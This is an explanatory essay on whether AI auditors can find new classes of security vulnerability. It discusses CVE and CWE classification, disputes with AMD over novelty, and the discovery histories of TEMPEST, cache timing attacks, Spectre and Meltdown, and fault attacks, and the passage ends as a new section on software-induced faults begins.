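# Whether AI auditors can discover new classes of vulnerability

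## What separates a new class of vulnerability from a new instance

AI auditors are AI systems, usually language models equipped with tools, that search software and hardware for flaws so that somebody can fix them. They do a growing share of vulnerability research and find flaws in large numbers. Whether they can also find kinds of flaw that nobody had described affects how far to trust a system after an AI has audited it. The answer depends on what counts as a new kind, and security researchers and vendors have no settled rule for that.

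### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule of a system. If a thief can push back the latch of a front door with a plastic card, he can break the rule that only people with a key may enter. In software, for example, a web shop might let any customer open another customer's invoices. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw. For the door, it is the card and the knack of sliding it. On a computer, it is a program or a specially made input. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

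An instance is one flaw in one product, such as a latch on one door that can be opened with a card, or a missing length check in one program. A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw with a common cause that recurs in many products. Latches that can be opened with a card are a class, and so are buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a region of memory than the region can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. A variant has the same cause but a different condition, as when a latch faces the other way and the thief needs a different tool.

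An automated search needs an oracle, a check for whether it has found something. The choice of oracle limits what the search can detect. In fuzzing, which means running a program or chip on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour, the oracle is usually a check for crashes. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss a bug that makes a web shop show a customer someone else's invoice, because the shop keeps running normally.

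A side channel is a physical or timing effect that reveals secrets even though the computation is correct. A processor's microarchitecture is the internal workings that its official instruction manual leaves out, such as caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and predictors (circuits that guess what a program will do next). Many attacks on processors use timing to infer what another program has done. For example, if data loads unusually fast, an attacker can guess that another program recently used it and left it in the cache.

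### Two public catalogues, and why neither measures novelty

Security people keep two public lists, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), both associated with MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. According to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a CWE entry identifies a type of mistake, while a specific flaw in a specific product gets a CVE number once it is public. PentesterLab's *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)* lists the Log4j flaw of 2021, a hole in a widely used logging library, as CVE-2021-44228 and its type as CWE-917, expression language injection.

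The people who set up CVE knew they were not building a classification. In May 1999, four months before the public launch, Craig (1999) agreed on the CVE board's mailing list with a colleague's remark that enumeration is not taxonomy, and asked whether the two might still have parallels.

One CVE number does not always correspond to one flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses" that someone can exploit, and the organisations that assign numbers are supposed to consider whether two problems are independently fixable. If a buffer overflow can happen only after an integer overflow (a number grows too large for its slot and wraps round to a wrong value), the two count as one vulnerability. For flaws in shared specifications, the 2024 wording reproduced in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new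 rules* gives one number to a specification that nobody can use securely, but if a secure way of using it exists, every vulnerable implementation gets its own. A discovery that undermines a whole protocol may therefore add one entry to the catalogue, compared with fifty for a routine mistake that fifty companies made. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, considers "independently fixable" too vague to apply in practice.

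Some discoveries never get a CVE number, even if they are original. Under the CVE Program's rules, a physical attack normally does not count as a vulnerability unless the product has a feature or a stated policy that defends against it. A way round a defence that everybody accepts as imperfect normally does not count either.

CVE totals are a weak guide even to the number of flaws, let alone the number of kinds of flaw. Jericho (2026) reports in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that the CVE Program published 48,175 entries in 2025, while VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE and much more, tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities in the same period. He concludes that at least 4,000 of the CVE entries do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. The year an entry was published may also differ from the year the flaw was disclosed.

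*Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) traced all 1,803 CVEs that papers at four leading security conferences had claimed as results over five years. It could find no confirmation or fix for 34 percent, and developers had explicitly disputed 52 of the CVEs. Papers on fuzzing mentioned 7.6 CVEs each on average, while 66 papers on differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, mentioned none. That gap reflects what each field produces and has little to do with how original its papers are. Similarly, a thousand CVEs would show that an AI auditor can find instances, if the entries hold up, but not whether it can find new classes.

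CWE looks more promising because it lists types of weakness. It arranges them in a hierarchy of four levels, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines by how many details an entry specifies, such as the behaviour at fault, the resource affected and the programming language.

| CWE level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Cannot be made any more abstract | Incorrect Calculation |
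| Class | Fixes one or two details, usually for any language or technology | Uncontrolled Resource Consumption |
| Base | Fixes two or three, enough to suggest how to detect and prevent it | Path traversal: a file name that leads outside the permitted folder |
| Variant | Fixes three to five, usually for one language or technology | A size calculation applied to a pointer, the address of some data, by mistake |

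The boundaries between the levels are imprecise. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* describes class entries as typically specifying two details, while the glossary gives one or two. The term "class" can also mislead newcomers, because a CWE class is broader than what most researchers mean by a vulnerability class. Most researchers would call format string flaws a class, for example, but CWE puts them at the narrower base level.

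Failing to match any CWE entry is a poor test of whether a find is new, because the upper-level entries are broad enough to match new classes too. In the chain that PentesterLab sets out, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a form field) falls under "Injection", which falls under "Improper Neutralization". If a catalogue had contained only that top entry before anybody had described SQL injection, a reviewer would have found a match and filed the discovery as known. MITRE uses "improper" as a catch-all for behaviour that is either missing or incorrect, so an entry worded that way covers every way of failing at the task. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Relationships*, a guide for people who sort flaws by urgency, warns against assigning real vulnerabilities to pillars, the top-level entries, because they are too general. Excluding pillars would not fix the test, though, because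 SQL injection would have matched "Injection", further down, just as easily.

The test can also wrongly count a find as new, because a missing entry may mean only that nobody has yet written up a familiar mistake for a particular programming language. And matching a find piece by piece misses new combinations. MITRE's example of a composite weakness is an attack on file shortcuts that depends on predictable names, loose permissions and bad timing together. Each of these has its own entry, but somebody had to notice that they work together. A developer can stop the attack by removing any one of them.

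### Four grades and three questions

Sorting discoveries into four grades of novelty helps because neither catalogue ranks them that way. A "family" here is a group of classes that share a broad mechanism.

1. A new instance of a known class. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, came from a missing length check, a mistake that programmers had known for decades.
2. A new variant or combination. An integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow joins two familiar mistakes, and the pairing turned up so often that MITRE gave it its own CWE entry.
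3. A new class within a known family. Format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions, joined an older family of flaws in handling untrusted input.
4. A new family that breaks an assumption most defenders held. Rowhammer showed that repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in its neighbours, when defenders had assumed that data in memory changes only if a program writes to it.

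Three questions help distinguish a new class of vulnerability from a new instance: had anyone already described the cause, do existing defences and tests cover it, and does it recur across unrelated products?

None of these tests is enough alone. Whether a cause counts as new depends on how abstractly earlier causes were described, which is the same problem that arises with CWE. Recurrence separates a class from an isolated flaw, but it takes time to establish because there may be only one known affected product at discovery. *Branch Privilege Injection*, a 2025 paper on processors, introduces what it calls "a class of vulnerabilities" in the branch predictors of all recent Intel chips and identifies three variants. The cause was new and the attack bypassed protections built into the hardware, which makes a fair case for a new class within a known family. The evidence of recurrence is weaker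 because it concerns only one manufacturer.

Spectre, a 2018 attack, recovers secrets from work a processor did on a wrong guess and then discarded. It is hard to classify by cause alone. In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, Randal (2023) observes that Spectre and related attacks combined existing techniques in a new way, with a more severe security impact than people had thought possible. Spectre still counts as a new class because hardware and software designers had relied on discarded work leaving nothing important behind, and existing defences did not cover the case where it did. An AI system that recombined old techniques to the same effect would deserve the same classification.

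### Two disputes over AMD processors

In 2026 the chip designer AMD published two security bulletins that show how researchers and a vendor can grade the same work differently.

In the earlier case, a group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam described floating-point value injection in 2021. Floating-point arithmetic is how computers handle numbers with fractional parts. In certain difficult calculations, an affected processor may briefly pass on a wrong result before correcting itself, and the work it does in the meantime can leave traces that reveal data. AMD listed the problem as CVE-2021-26314. In *Speculative Code Store Bypass and Floating-Point Value Injection*, AMD rated the issues medium in severity and said it believed that an attacker could exploit them only together with certain software flaws.

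Five years later, a team at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, built an automated tester for processors. *TREVEX* (Weber, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running it on 20 microarchitectures from three manufacturers. One result looked like the 2021 problem but did not need denormal inputs, which are numbers extremely close to zero that processors store in a special format. According to AMD (2026), the researchers noted the similarity but initially reported a new issue because the trigger differed. AMD placed it under the 2021 number, arguing that existing descriptions of the problem do not specifically require denormal inputs and that the existing advice on defending against it remains valid.

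The researchers classified the flaw by its trigger, while AMD classified it by the scope of the earlier description and guidance. Their disagreement is partly about vocabulary. In the published paper, Weber and colleagues call the flaw a new variant, which is close to AMD's view. The team's code repository, CISPA's *Trevex*, still lists it as "Novel", but under a definition that includes new variants and even known flaws on chips where nobody had previously seen them. A new instance of an old class is therefore also "novel" under that definition. Anyone counting "novel" results from automated tools has to check which definition applies.

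There was also a practical disagreement about whether the old defences work against the variant. An independent analysis, *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), finds AMD's position defensible because the 2021 guidance, as written, does stop it. But the original researchers had framed the problem around denormal inputs, and some developers may have built narrower defences that check only for those. Such defences would miss the new trigger, whereas removing the awkward case altogether covers both triggers. Some software can't use this broader defence because it has to follow the arithmetic standard exactly, so only a code review can show whether it is protected.

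AMD does issue new CVE numbers when it thinks a finding calls for one. On the same day, AMD (2026) assigned CVE-2025-54505 to another result from the CISPA team, a leak of leftover data from the circuit that divides floating-point numbers, and described a new protective setting for the affected chips. AMD rated the severity low, at 2.0 out of 10, so a new number does not imply a severe flaw. It does not prove a new class either. Other leaks of leftover data from processors were already public, and AMD lists only products from its first two generations of Zen chips, so "variant" seems the better label. In an older bulletin, *LFENCE/JMP Mitigation Update for CVE-2017-5715*, AMD gave a new number to the discovery that one recommended defence against Spectre might not be sufficient. These decisions suggest that AMD mainly considers whether its published advice still works, although it does not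 state this as a general rule.

That is a sensible test for customers who need to know whether to do anything, but it leaves the judgment to a party with an interest in the result. Vendors commonly assign the identifying numbers for flaws in their own products, and Schloegel and colleagues point out that a company may benefit from withholding them, since a short list makes its products look safer. Nothing in the floating-point case shows that AMD acted for that reason.

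In the other, simpler dispute, AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (August 2026) responds to a paper on speculative return-oriented programming. Return-oriented programming is a long-established attack technique that strings together fragments of code already present in a program. The speculative version does this while a processor is briefly working ahead on a wrong guess. The researcher, Milad Esrafilian, presented it as a technique that makes attacks possible even where few suitable fragments exist, along with a tool that is better at finding them. AMD answered that the work "does not describe a new vulnerability" and builds mainly on Spectre Variant 1, so existing guidance still applies.

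The paper bases its claim to novelty on what an attacker can now do, while AMD bases its judgement on the underlying cause and the remedy. Both can be right, and the result fits the grade of new variant or combination. However, AMD's answer covers defences but not tests. If a better tool finds fragments that earlier tools missed, software that passed an earlier scan may need another, even though the advice on protecting it has not changed.

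### Why the grade matters to a defender

A new instance of a known class requires one repair, whereas a new class requires defenders to recheck products that had already passed inspection, because nobody had inspected them for it. Once researchers have described the class, defenders can write a rule for it, search old code for further cases, and sometimes change a compiler or a chip so that the mistake no longer does harm.

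Automated tools share this problem because their makers usually build them from what is already known. De Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues report in *Phantom Trails* that current processor fuzzers have to narrow their search with templates of known vulnerabilities, and so risk overfitting to them. Weber and colleagues report that people discovered most Spectre-type attacks by hand, and that earlier automated methods either looked for variants of known attacks or needed strict assumptions, such as access to the chip's internal design. MITRE notes that automatic analysis of software code may miss flaws in business rules because the operations involved produce no clear error, as with the web shop's invoices.

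A reviewer who knows about buffer overflows can examine any program to see whether it checks the length of its input. Before 2018, chip reviewers had no comparable check for secrets that could be recovered from work a processor did speculatively and then discarded, so a design could pass every check on their list and still have that flaw.

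## How attacks through side channels and processor internals were found

Machines have long leaked information despite passing every check on their reviewers' lists. The earliest well-documented case is an encryption machine from the Second World War, which leaked even though its cipher was sound.

### The oscilloscope at Bell Labs

The American Army and Navy protected their main teletype links with one-time tapes. A Bell Telephone machine called the 131-B2 mixer combined each character of a message with a random character from a tape, and operators were never supposed to reuse a tape, so an eavesdropper who intercepted the encrypted message could learn nothing from it.

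NSA's *TEMPEST*, a secret history that the US National Security Agency printed in its own journal, describes a test of one of these mixers in a Bell laboratory. A researcher noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab, which drew changes in voltage as a line, showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. After studying the spikes more closely, the researcher could read the original message from them.

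Engineers had known since the 1880s that sudden changes in an electric current give off radio waves, but Bell had still sold the mixer to the military as secure. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anybody could exploit such faint signals in the field and told Bell to prove that it could be done. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text the centre had been processing.

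After the proof, Bell built a shielded mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because it trapped heat and was hard to maintain. The Corps instead told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across. After the war the people involved went home, the services scattered or destroyed the files, and the problem was forgotten. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem on the same model of mixer and read messages from a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

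This time American analysts tested every other cipher machine they had, and all of them radiated. They then found that the voltage on a machine's power line varied with the number of rotors turning, and that an ordinary microphone in the room could pick up enough sound to reveal the message. They found these later leaks by looking for them, after an accident had exposed the first. These leaks were a new family in the grades of novelty set out earlier, because they disproved the assumption that a machine is secure if its cipher is secure.

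### Covert channels, timing and power

In 1973 Butler Lampson, a computer scientist working outside the secret agencies, published a short note on what he called the confinement problem. For example, a customer might run someone else's tax program on a shared computer and want to be sure that it cannot pass his figures to its author. Lampson listed the ways it might do so. The least obvious was for the program to vary how heavily it used the computer, so that a second program could read a message from the changes in the machine's speed. He called routes of this kind covert channels. He found them by thinking through how a program affects its surroundings, and the note reports no attack on a real system.

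Around 1991 Wei-Ming Hu was working on the VAX security kernel, which the Digital Equipment Corporation had designed to keep several virtual computers apart on one machine. Digital wanted the American government's highest security rating for it, which required a search for covert channels. Hu described one that ran through the processor's cache. One program could signal by filling parts of the cache, and another could receive the signal by detecting that its own data took longer to load. He also published defences, including one that made the system's clocks imprecise. The compulsory audit led to this discovery by requiring a search for unintended channels in general, without specifying the cache in advance.

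Lampson and Hu both considered programs designed to leak information, whereas a side-channel attack exploits what a program reveals unintentionally as it runs. Paul Kocher publicly made this step for cryptography in 1996. He had programmed before going to Stanford, was interested in mathematics and biology, and planned to become a vet (Yost, 2023, *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher*). He observed that common ways of computing with a secret key do more work for some digits of the key than for others, so someone who times enough operations can work out the key piece by piece. RSA, one of the encryption methods he attacked, had been public for eighteen years, and the measurements needed little more than an accurate clock.

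Three years later Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun applied the same reasoning to power consumption in their paper on differential power analysis. The chip in a smart card draws slightly more or less current depending on the data it is handling. Noise hides the difference in a single recording of the current, but statistical analysis of many recordings reveals it. They recovered keys from cards designed to keep the keys secret from anyone holding the card.

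Kocher had mentioned in 1996 that caches might also leak keys, and a few cryptographers took up the idea. In 2002 Dan Page worked out an attack on the DES cipher and tried it on a simulated cache. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete key for AES, the successor to DES, by timing a server from another computer. The same year Colin Percival showed that one program could recover another's RSA key by monitoring a cache they shared. By 2006 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer had extracted the key to an encrypted Linux disk from 65 milliseconds of measurements.

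That last result came about fourteen years after Hu's cache channel. One likely explanation for the gap is that Hu wrote for builders of military systems, who worried about programs written to leak secrets, while the people who broke ciphers read other literature and had a different attacker in mind. Hardware can't have been the obstacle, because ordinary computers had caches throughout that period.

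### What Spectre and Meltdown exploit

Researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown together in January 2018. Both attacks read their results out of a cache, but they used a new way to get secrets into it, through speculative execution.

Processors are much faster than memory. A read from the nearest cache takes around 5 clock cycles, and a read from main memory takes around 200 (Fogh, 2017, *Negative Result*). Instead of waiting for memory, the processor guesses what the program will do next and carries on. It keeps the extra work if the guess was right and discards it if the guess was wrong (Kocher, *Technical Projects*). But discarding the work does not restore the cache to its earlier state.

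In an imaginary archive, a clerk starts on each request before the front desk has checked the visitor's pass. A visitor without a pass asks the clerk to look up the first letter of a name in a sealed file and then fetch the public folder for that letter. The desk refuses the request and the clerk hands over nothing, but the public folder is already on his table. When the visitor then asks for each public folder in turn, that one arrives faster than the others, so the visitor learns the letter.

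That is roughly how Meltdown works. The sealed file is the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the clerk's table is the cache. In Spectre, the visitor gets the clerk used to a routine instead of asking for the sealed file. When somebody with a pass then makes a request, the clerk guesses wrongly and starts on an errand nobody ordered. The visitor then checks which folder is on the table.

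According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some with ARM designs, but apparently none from AMD. Spectre affected far more. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, describes Spectre as an attack on the basic approach to building a fast processor, because it needs only caches, speculative execution and branch prediction (guessing which instructions a program will run next), features that practically all fast processors have.

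### The ingredients that were already public

The scheme that lets a processor run instructions out of order comes from a 1967 article by Robert Tomasulo of IBM. The technology site Hackaday (2018) reports that a paper from the early 1990s warned about caches fetching data across privilege boundaries, which separate what ordinary programs may access from what only the operating system may access. No one turned that warning into an attack for about twenty years.

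Anders Fogh, a malware analyst at the German company G DATA, came close to finding Meltdown. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he traces the more recent steps, taking the cache attacks of about 2005 as the foundation. In 2013 Ralf Hund and colleagues noticed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before it reports an error. They could not see the data, but they could locate the kernel, which defeated a defence that places it at a random position. In 2014 Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published Flush+Reload, a precise way of watching a cache.

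Discoveries came faster in 2016. In *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, Fogh and Gruss (2016) presented another way to locate the kernel and told a security conference that attackers could get in through a processor's design, without any software bug. Gruss worked at Graz University of Technology in Austria. Another team found that branch prediction leaked information, and Felix Wilhelm extended their method to hypervisors, the software that keeps virtual computers apart.

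By the end of that year, in Fogh's words, the Meltdown bug was "surrounded on all sides". He calls it a single blind spot on the map and says most people who knew the map did not believe there was a bug there.

### Fogh's negative result

Gruss was one of the doubters. The Taipei Times (2018) reports that he and Fogh talked about the theory late into the night at the 2016 conference, and that Gruss told Fogh chipmakers would have caught such a glaring hole in testing. His Graz colleague Michael Schwarz thought it would be too big a blunder for Intel to have made. Fogh made the connection to speculative execution around the end of 2016 and pitched the idea in Graz in March 2017, but everybody there was busy and sceptical, and they agreed to finish other work first.

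Fogh's job was helping clients with malware and break-ins, so he did most of his processor research after hours. He returned to it in July, when he had some free evenings. According to the processor's official manual, an ordinary program cannot read kernel memory. Fogh wanted to know what happens between the processor fetching the data and rejecting the request. His theory depended on four assumptions: the processor keeps executing later instructions after a forbidden read, it does so for long enough to be useful, those instructions can change the cache, and they can use the forbidden data.

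His measurements on one Intel laptop chip supported the first three. He saw no sign of the fourth, and concluded that Intel probably replaced the forbidden value with zero. He published the failure on 28 July under the title "Negative Result". He also wrote that he felt he had opened a Pandora's box, because his tests had shown that discarded work leaves measurable traces and that the processor keeps executing instructions after a program crosses the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel.

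Fogh's two positive findings were right, and the attacks announced five months later depend on them. His conclusion about the data was wrong. Although his hypothesis was correct, he tested a chip from a generation that Meltdown affects and recorded it as safe on this point. He later attributed the negative result to having simplified his test too far.

### Horn, Kocher, Cyberus and Graz

By the time Fogh published, Intel had known about the problem for eight weeks. Jann Horn, then 22, worked for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. According to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018), Horn began reading Intel's processor manuals, which run to thousands of pages, in late April 2017 to make sure the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. He read that data from a wrong guess stays in the chip, and realised that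 his code might leak secrets.

Horn discussed this with Wilhelm, by then a colleague at Google, who pointed him to similar research that he and others had done. Horn realized that he could invert those techniques to push the processor into guesses it would not normally make, which he called "a big aha moment". He reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June.

In Scientific American's *Meltdown and Spectre Expose the Dark Side of Superfast Computers*, Kocher says he came to Spectre from a general question about where the industry had traded security for performance and added complexity along the way. He had sold his company and had time for hands-on research. He learned of Google's work only after he had built working attacks and reported the issue.

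The team at Cyberus Technology, a German firm, started from Fogh's blog post. One evening in late November, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer, and friends in Dresden tried to make sense of the post. The Taipei Times reports that he then went home, started experimenting and had a breakthrough at two in the morning. Fortune (2018) lists him and his colleague Werner Haas among the independent discoverers of Meltdown.

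The Graz researchers, who had turned Fogh down in March, got their decisive clue from the behaviour of large companies. In May 2017, in Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, they had offered the Linux community a patch called KAISER, which hides most of the kernel while ordinary programs run. They meant it to stop attackers from locating the kernel, but it also blocks Meltdown, which they did not yet know about.

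In the autumn, Gruss and his colleagues noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing to get the KAISER patch into Linux, sometimes without giving reasons. Amazon had found that one patch made certain operations take about 400 percent longer and still wanted every Linux user to have it. The small problem KAISER addressed didn't justify that slowdown, so they concluded that there must be a bigger one. On 3 December they tested the attack themselves and it worked. *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw* (Busvine, 2018) reports that they had until then thought it only theoretically possible. They told Intel the next day, at about the same time as Cyberus, and on 13 December Intel informed both teams that Horn and others had found the flaw first.

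### What the near-simultaneous discovery implies

Personal computers had used speculative execution for about two decades before several groups found the flaw in it, all within a few months. The groups were less independent than a reader might assume from a list of credits.

| Finder | Starting point | Link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Horn | Checking whether the hardware could run his code | Used published work by Wilhelm and knew of the Graz group's; reported before Fogh's post |
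| Kocher | Asking where speed had cost security | Did not know of Google's work until he had reported |
| Fogh | Methods for locating the kernel | Had worked with the Graz group; reached a partial result |
| Cyberus | Fogh's post | Direct |
| Graz | Fogh's pitch, then the companies' interest in KAISER | Direct |

Horn and Kocher clearly made the discovery independently of each other, and Fogh got partway there independently of both. Gruss's statement to Davies that Horn was "working from scratch" is an overstatement, given what Horn himself says about the earlier research.

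Fogh explains why researchers found the same flaw independently by comparing processor research to mapping unexplored country. They all start from the same published results, see much the same frontier, and so tend to take the same paths. He and Gruss had separately come up with the same ideas several times before they decided to work together. On this view, published work had made the flaw much easier to find by 2017 than it would have been ten years earlier.

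Rambus' *Paul Kocher talks Meltdown and Spectre* quotes Kocher telling an audience that the flaws should have been found fifteen years earlier, and "not by me, in my spare time". That would have been around 2003, when cache attacks on ciphers were still mostly theoretical, so his date is probably a little early. By 2006, though, methods for reading secrets out of a cache were public and fast processors had used speculative execution for years, so a basic version of Spectre was probably discoverable for most of the following decade. The work of 2013 to 2016 made it easier to see, which supports Fogh, but Kocher's own route suggests that a person who asked the right question could find it without much of that work.

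For most of that decade, people seem to have had no reason to look. Kocher told the Taipei Times that the processor designers "were looking at performance and not looking at security". Outside researchers assumed Intel must have checked. Both groups could therefore take the years without a reported attack as reassurance, although few people had tried to find one.

A flaw that lies between published results from neighbouring fields looks like a promising target for an AI auditor that has read all of them and can work on the problem full time. But reading was only part of the work in 2017. Fogh had read everything and formed the right hypothesis, but got the wrong answer from his experiment. The Graz team had heard the idea from him directly and set it aside.

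Once the class was public, finding more attacks of the same kind became much easier. Schneier (2018) reports in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* that by November researchers had discovered seven more in a systematic study, in addition to several variants from earlier that year. He had expected this because Spectre and Meltdown had shown people where to look. Others later found ways round some of the defences.

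### Domas and AMD's memory controllers

People still find processor flaws by questioning the assumptions behind a design. In the summer of 2026 Christopher Domas, a security researcher known for exploring undocumented features of processors, published a way to bypass the memory protection of some older AMD chips. InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) explains how it works. The processor checks whether software may use a given address, then passes the request to the memory controller, a circuit that converts the address into a position on the memory chips. Domas found that software could change this conversion, so that a request for a permitted address passes the check but reaches protected memory.

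As proof, his tool reads and writes memory that is normally closed even to the operating system, such as that used by System Management Mode, in which low-level firmware runs. The chips date from the early 2010s, and AMD's public documentation describes the controller's settings.

The attack is less dangerous in practice than it might seem in principle. InfoQ writes at one point that "unprivileged software" can do this, but later says that the attack requires control of the kernel. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) also says that the attacker must already have administrator rights. AMD lists two processor families, 15h and 16h, and plans no fix because both are too old to receive security updates.

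The finding also has a precedent. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* covers a report from Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, who used memory aliasing, in which different addresses refer to the same memory, to threaten the protection of encrypted virtual machines. Their attack requires physical access to the motherboard, and AMD also declined to fix it, because its published threat model excludes such attackers. Domas needed only software. "New variant" seems a fair grade for the finding, although it matters to anyone who assumed that memory aliasing required physical access.

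Neither InfoQ nor AMD mentions AI in connection with the discovery, so the case is not evidence for or against AI auditors. Domas did automate one step, using a constraint solver, a conventional program that finds values to fit a set of equations, to work out the altered address map from his measurements. CISPA describes an attack on newer chips called StackWarp, which can take over a virtual machine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 if hyperthreading is switched on.

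### What these histories leave out

All of these accounts work backwards from a success. Fogh's post is unusual because he published what still looked like a failure, and it is remembered mainly because he turned out to be nearly right. People who read the same manuals in 2010 and saw nothing, or who had the idea and dropped it, as the Graz team did in March 2017, seldom write about it. So nobody can work out from these cases how often a search for a new class of vulnerability succeeds, or how much effort it usually takes. The people involved also remember events differently. Within days of the announcement, Horn told a conference that he had heard nothing from Intel for months after his report, while a Google spokesman said that the two sides had been in touch regularly.

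Secret discoveries are missing too. The public learned about eavesdropping on electronic equipment largely through work separate from the secret research. In 1985, some four decades after Bell's spike, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck described how to reconstruct the picture on a computer display from a distance. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that the necessary equipment later became available to amateurs. Jeffrey Friedman wrote the NSA's own account in 1972, but it had only recently become public when Schneier (2009) linked to it in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*.

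Other governments may have known just as early. Friedman points out that in 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced less interference. He also describes a leak through sound as the fifth phenomenon that American analysts found. The next three headings are "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies", but censors removed almost everything under them in the released copy.

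## How fault attacks and software attack classes were found, and what the histories share

In a fault attack, unlike a side-channel attack, the machine makes a computing error that an attacker uses to learn or change something protected. Engineers had studied such errors as a reliability problem for nearly twenty years before anyone published an attack on encryption that relied on them.

### Radioactive packaging

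In the late 1970s, random failures appeared in a memory chip that Intel had introduced in 1974, according to Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*. Two Intel researchers found that the cause was the chip's packaging, which contained traces of uranium and thorium. May and Woods (1979) explain in *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories* that an alpha particle from these decaying metals could pass through the chip and release enough charge to change one stored bit.

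Chip makers responded with purer materials and with codes that detect and correct wrong bits. This made sense for rare, random errors. An attacker would instead have had to ask what someone could gain by waiting for a wrong bit or causing one.

### A secret key from one wrong signature

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, researchers at the American telephone research company Bellcore, asked that question about encryption and announced an answer in September 1996. Their paper *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* described what they called a theoretical model. They had worked out on paper that a device can reveal its secret key if it makes a mistake while signing a message.

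Their best-known result concerns RSA, whose public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can forge signatures. Most devices compute a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them, which is about four times as fast as computing it whole. If an error spoils only one half, the faulty signature differs from the correct one by a multiple of one prime but not of the other. The attacker can then find that prime by computing the largest number that divides both the difference and the public number.

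Suppose the public number is 77, the product of the secret primes 7 and 11. The correct signature on some message is 25, and a faulty one is 47. The difference is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11. Real primes are hundreds of digits long, but this calculation is still quick at that size, while finding the primes from the public number alone is impractical.

Any kind of error works, as long as it affects only one half. Arjen Lenstra soon noticed that an attacker who knows the message does not need the correct signature. The Bellcore group had started from a harder case, RSA without the shortcut, where an attacker needs about a thousand faulty signatures.

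Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton still described the attacks as "currently theoretical" in the journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), and knew of no published experiment. All the parts of the attacks had been public for some time. Jean-Jacques Quisquater and Chantal Couvreur had published the shortcut in 1982, and an American government standard for encryption equipment had suggested that hardware faults might endanger security, without showing how. The remedy also existed, since engineers who protect satellites from radiation already knew how to catch computing errors, but Boneh and colleagues remark that these engineers might not know that their methods mattered for encryption.

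This was a new family of attacks. Defenders had assumed that a key was safe if the algorithm was sound and the device was sealed, and had not considered what an attacker could learn from the device's errors.

### From paper to smart cards in six weeks

Bellcore's publicity said the attack applied only to public-key systems such as RSA. Ciphers such as DES, in which both parties share one secret key, scramble bits without RSA's neat algebra, and Boneh said that attacking them would take another algorithm. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had one within a month. About six years earlier, they had developed a way to attack ciphers by comparing encryptions of slightly different messages. *A New Cryptanalytic Attack on DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1996) applied similar reasoning to pairs of encryptions of the same message, one correct and one faulty. The new attack could find the key from fewer than 200 encrypted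 messages, and it needed about the same number for triple DES, which people had thought practically unbreakable.

They ran their analysis on a personal computer. Critics in the press objected that nobody had shown radiation could produce such convenient one-bit errors in a real card. Anderson and Kuhn, in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, agreed that radiation was more likely to damage the card's software and crash it. But they knew of a method that worked on real cards, which was to disturb the clock or power supply briefly so that the card skips or garbles an instruction.

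The two researchers did not claim to have invented the glitch technique. It seems to have come from pay-television hackers, who had known about it for at least a year. The hackers used it to make a card send out more of its memory than it should, including key material, but had not tried it on the encryption itself. On 7 November 1996, about six weeks after the Bellcore announcement, one of the researchers pointed out on internet newsgroups that such glitches were just what the attack on RSA needed. For DES, the researchers calculated that choosing which instruction to disturb would reduce the number of encrypted messages needed to fewer than ten.

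Until that autumn, the cryptographers who had a theory of what faults do to a cipher had no good way to cause them, and the pay-television hackers who could cause faults didn't have the theory. Anderson and Kuhn were familiar with both groups' work. They had written a paper on attacking smart cards months earlier but held it back by agreement with a manufacturer, to give banks time to take precautions.

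### Causing faults by software

For the next twenty years, attackers generally needed physical access to a device to cause such faults in its processor. Then researchers found that software could cause them through the processor's power management.

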